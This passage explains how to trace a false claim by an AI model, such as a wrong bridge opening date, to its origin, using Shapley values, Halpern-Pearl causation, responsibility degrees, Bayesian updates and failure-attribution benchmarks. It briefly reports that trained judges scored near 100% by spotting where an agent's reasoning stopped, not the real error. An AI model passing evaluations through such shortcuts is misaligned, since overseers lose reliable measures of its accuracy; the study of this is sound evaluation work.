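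The deployer can therefore directly measure only two of the four probabilities, 0.85 with the original prompt and 0.80 in a closed-book rerun. To estimate the others, the deployer can replace the bridge's name with an invented one in both the question and the saved page. The model has no memory of the invented bridge, so the rate of "1931" approximates the probability with the page alone. Asking about the invented bridge without the page approximates the probability with neither source. These estimates are rough because a model may treat an unfamiliar name more cautiously.

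With all four numbers, the deployer can calculate *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for dividing an outcome among contributors. A contributor's share is the average of what it adds over every order in which the contributors could arrive. The page adds 0.75 if it comes first and 0.05 if the memory is already there:

page's share = ½ × (0.80 − 0.05) + ½ × (0.85 − 0.80) = 0.40

The memory also gets 0.40, so the two shares add up to 0.80, the whole difference between having both sources and having neither. If the deployer had only the closed-book result, the page's share would be very uncertain. It would be 0.025 if the page had no effect without the memory, and 0.40 if the page worked as well alone as it does here.

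### Halpern and Pearl on actual causes

Philosophers call this problem *actual causation*, the study of what caused one particular event rather than events in general. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) describes the definitions of actual causation by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl as by far the most influential, although dozens of papers have tried to improve on them.

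These definitions describe a situation with equations. In a simplified version of the bridge case, the assistant answers 1931 whenever it has at least one source:

claim = max(page, memory)

Each variable is 1 if the thing it stands for is present and 0 if it is absent. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses the same equation for a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match would have started.

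Under the 2001 and 2005 versions of the definition, an investigator may imagine changes to the rest of the situation, within limits. If the model had never learned the date, the claim would have depended on the page, so the page is a cause. The memory is a cause for the same reason. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares these definitions with the NESS test from legal theory, which counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. Each source is sufficient alone, so both are causes under that test too.

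The 2015 version is stricter because the investigator may hold other facts fixed only as they actually were. The model knew the date, so removing the page alone changes nothing. The page and the memory count as a cause only together, and each is part of that cause.

If one source acted first, all versions count only that source as a cause. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it just before Billy's would have. Once the equations include whose rock hit the bottle, Suzy's throw is a cause and Billy's is not. The bridge case would be similar if the model copied the date from the page and its own memory never affected the output. An investigator would need evidence from the model's internal activity to show this. Such cases may also be rare, because the page and the memory can both make the model more likely to output "1931" at the same time.

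Halpern also shows that adding variables for the mechanism can change which things count as causes. Two investigators who agree on the facts could therefore reach different conclusions if they describe the assistant at different levels of detail.

### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a number:

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

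Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this cause. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote could decide the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each winning vote has a degree of 1. In the bridge case, the page would become decisive if the memory were absent, so k is 1 and each source has a degree of 1/2. If five retrieved pages and the model's memory were each enough to produce the date, each of the six would have a degree of 1/6.

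Chockler and Halpern define *blame* as the degree of responsibility that someone could have expected before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has a live bullet and none of them knows which. That marksman has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but all ten have a blame of 1/10. A tourist office that published the wrong year could likewise have high responsibility for the assistant's error but little blame, if it had copied the year from a city record that seemed reliable.

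### Where Shapley values disagree

Suppose instead that the assistant can produce the false date only by combining both sources. The page gives 1930 as the year the ferry closed, and the model learned in training that the bridge opened a year later. The table compares this with the original case.

| | Either source is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| P("1931") with neither source | 0.05 | 0.05 |
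| With the page alone | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| With memory alone | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| With both | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Fall after removing the page | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Shapley value of each source | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Degree of responsibility of each source | 1/2 | 1 |

The Shapley values are identical, but correcting the page would fix most of the errors in one case and almost none in the other. An investigator should therefore report the four probabilities along with any shares calculated from them.

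The two measures can also rank contributors differently. Suppose the assistant answers 1931 if it remembers the date or if two pages agree on it, but one page alone is not enough. The memory and each page have a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If we treat the outcome as certain, the Shapley values are 2/3 for the memory and 1/6 for each page, because the memory can produce the claim alone. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) gives an example with this structure. It notes that degrees of responsibility are meant to be comparable between situations, whereas a Shapley-based value compares the contributors within one situation.

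Shapley values also depend on what "without the page" means. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) consider two cars that collide on a snowy road after neither brakes. They compare each car's action with the best it could have done. The car that had an 80% chance of stopping if it had braked gets a share of 0.64, and the one that had a 40% chance gets 0.24. The remaining 0.12 is the probability that they would have crashed even if both had braked.

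In the bridge example, the equivalent is to replace the wrong page with a correct one instead of deleting it. Suppose that with the correct page, the probability of "1931" is 0.10 if the model remembers the wrong date and 0.01 if it doesn't. The wrong page's share then rises from 0.40 to 0.77, and the memory's share falls to 0.07. A publisher who wanted to look less responsible would therefore prefer the comparison with no page.

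When many contributors do the same thing, judging each one separately can assign almost no responsibility to any of them. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) gives the example of 100 fishermen who overfish a lake when ten would have been enough to wipe out the fish. Each expected the others to overfish, so judged individually, each gets almost no blame. Friedenberg and Halpern instead assess the group's blame first and then divide it among the members using Shapley values. The same reasoning applies to 100 websites that copied the wrong date.

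### Combining imperfect evidence

Even when a claim has only one origin, no single test may identify it. Bayes' rule combines the result of a test with what the investigator believed beforehand:

probability after the test ∝ probability before × probability of the result under that origin

Suppose that, before testing, the investigator gives retrieval a probability of 0.5, memory 0.2 and unsupported generation 0.3. A closed-book rerun then repeats the false date. Assume this would happen with a probability of 0.2 if the claim came from retrieval, 0.8 if it came from memory and 0.1 if the model made it up. Multiplying each cause's initial probability by the probability of this result gives 0.10, 0.16 and 0.03. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.29, gives updated probabilities of about 0.34 for retrieval, 0.55 for memory and 0.10 for unsupported generation.

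Memory is now the most probable origin, but its probability is only just over half. Different starting assumptions give very different results.

| Before the rerun: retrieval / memory / unsupported | After the rerun: retrieval / memory / unsupported |
|---|---|
| 0.50 / 0.20 / 0.30 | 0.34 / 0.55 / 0.10 |
| 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.18 / 0.73 / 0.09 |
| 0.80 / 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.64 / 0.32 / 0.04 |
| 0.10 / 0.10 / 0.80 | 0.11 / 0.44 / 0.44 |

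The rerun multiplies the odds of memory over retrieval by four, so memory ends up more probable unless retrieval started out at least four times as probable. The investigator should write down the starting probabilities before running the test, ideally basing them on earlier errors by the same assistant. The values 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1 should come from experiments with planted falsehoods, where the ground truth is known.

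More evidence can reverse the result. Suppose a support audit then finds a retrieved page that gives 1931. The probability of finding such a page is 0.95 if the claim came from retrieval, 0.3 if it came from memory and 0.05 if it was unsupported generation. The probabilities of the three sources become 0.66, 0.33 and 0.01, so retrieval is now the most likely source.

Multiplying the results of several tests this way is valid only if, for a given origin, one result doesn't make another more likely. Two similar tests may not meet this condition. If the investigator counted the closed-book result twice, the probability of memory would rise from 0.55 to 0.85 without any new evidence.

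The calculation also assumes that exactly one origin is correct. To allow for more than one, the investigator could start with probabilities of 0.4 for retrieval alone, 0.1 for memory alone, 0.2 for both and 0.3 for neither. If the rerun repeats the claim with a probability of 0.8 whenever the model remembers the date, the probability of both rises to 0.46. Retrieval alone and memory alone each end up at 0.23.

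### Tests of automatic blame assignment

Some assistants divide a task among several *agents*, model-driven components that might plan the work, search the web or write the answer. A false claim can then enter at any of dozens of steps. In *automated failure attribution*, a language model reads the log of a failed run and names the agent and step responsible.

The best-known test is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs annotated with the decisive mistake. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on the benchmark's two parts, whose runs average 9 and 29 steps.

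| Model | Right agent, short runs | Right step, short runs | Right agent, long runs | Right step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |

The models did much better than guessing a step at random, which would succeed about 11% of the time on a 9-step run and 3% on a 29-step run. But even the best model named the wrong step in most of the long runs. The published percentages imply only 63 short and 28 long test runs, so the gap between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on the long ones is a single run.

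Better search procedures have not clearly solved the problem. *FALAT* (2026), which follows dependencies between steps, reported 46.0% step accuracy on the short runs and 29.1% on the long ones. GPT-5.6 Terra scored higher on both short and long runs with a direct prompt, though the two studies may not have used the same runs.

Annotators can also be wrong about which step caused a failure. *Who&When Pro*, a successor to the benchmark, therefore replays the beginning of a successful run exactly and then injects an error, which produced 12,326 failed runs with known faulty steps. According to *DeFA* (2026), some of these runs still have more than one acceptable answer.

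Planted errors can also leave superficial clues to their location. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found such clues in a subset of 311 runs of a text-game agent. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 identified the faulty step in 56–59% of these runs, while a simple word-based classifier that looked at each step separately identified it in all of them. In all but one run, the agent's written reasoning also stopped at the planted error, so choosing the last step with reasoning was right 99.7% of the time.

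Judges that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored almost 100%, but their accuracy fell by 31–99 points when the researchers added reasoning after the error. Untrained judges lost at most 9 points. The trained judges had largely learned to find where the reasoning stopped, which would be useless in a real investigation.

Accuracy on planted errors is also a poor guide to accuracy on natural ones. On another benchmark, AFTraj, a word-based classifier and GPT-4.1 each found 50.3% of the errors overall. The classifier found 65.7% of the planted errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. Much of this gap may come from differences in subject, since all the coding errors were planted and most of the errors in agent tasks were natural. A deployer should therefore test an automatic judge on natural errors from its product,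 and treat the judge's answer as a suggestion for which step to rerun.

### Wording a finding

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a log can't distinguish a cause from something that merely happened alongside the failure. They propose that anyone who blames an agent's behaviour on something in its history should restore the run at that point, change only the suspected cause and let the agent continue. A method that estimates the result without a rerun would need to be validated against such experiments.

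They also want investigators to measure how closely a restored run matches the original. In their test, which involved no language model, they saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools failed at random. Five restored copies of each state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states lacked the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed every difference. A deployer should therefore compare its replays with the original answer as well as with each other. For a hosted model that doesn't allow exact replay, the deployer can compare rates over many runs.

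Three grades of wording would let a reader see how strong a finding is. "Supported" here means that there is evidence for the finding, not that a document states the claim.

| Wording | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent with | The evidence fits this origin, but the investigator has not ruled out others | "A retrieved page gives 1931, which is consistent with retrieval" |
| Supported by | At least one test favors this origin over named alternatives, with a known or stated error rate | "Extraction of the article, with 99 controls, supports training as the origin" |
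| Shown by intervention | Changing the suspected cause alters the rate of the claim in repeated runs, with a control change and a check that the replay matches the original | "Replacing the date on every page that gave it lowered the rate of '1931' from 82% to 6%" |

A deployer can reach the highest grade for findings about retrieved pages, system instructions and stored notes. Reaching it for training data would require retraining the model, so most such findings can reach only "supported by". Findings of unsupported generation are also limited to that grade, because an invented claim has no source to remove. Without a public record of Copilot's answer, the West Midlands finding of "an AI hallucination" doesn't reach even the lowest grade for any particular origin.

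A finding should also state whether the suspected cause was necessary to produce the claim and whether it was sufficient. In the case with two sufficient sources, the deployer could write: "Intervention shows that the assistant gives 1931 in 80% of runs without the page, so the page was not necessary. Tests with an invented bridge support the conclusion that the page would have been sufficient by itself."
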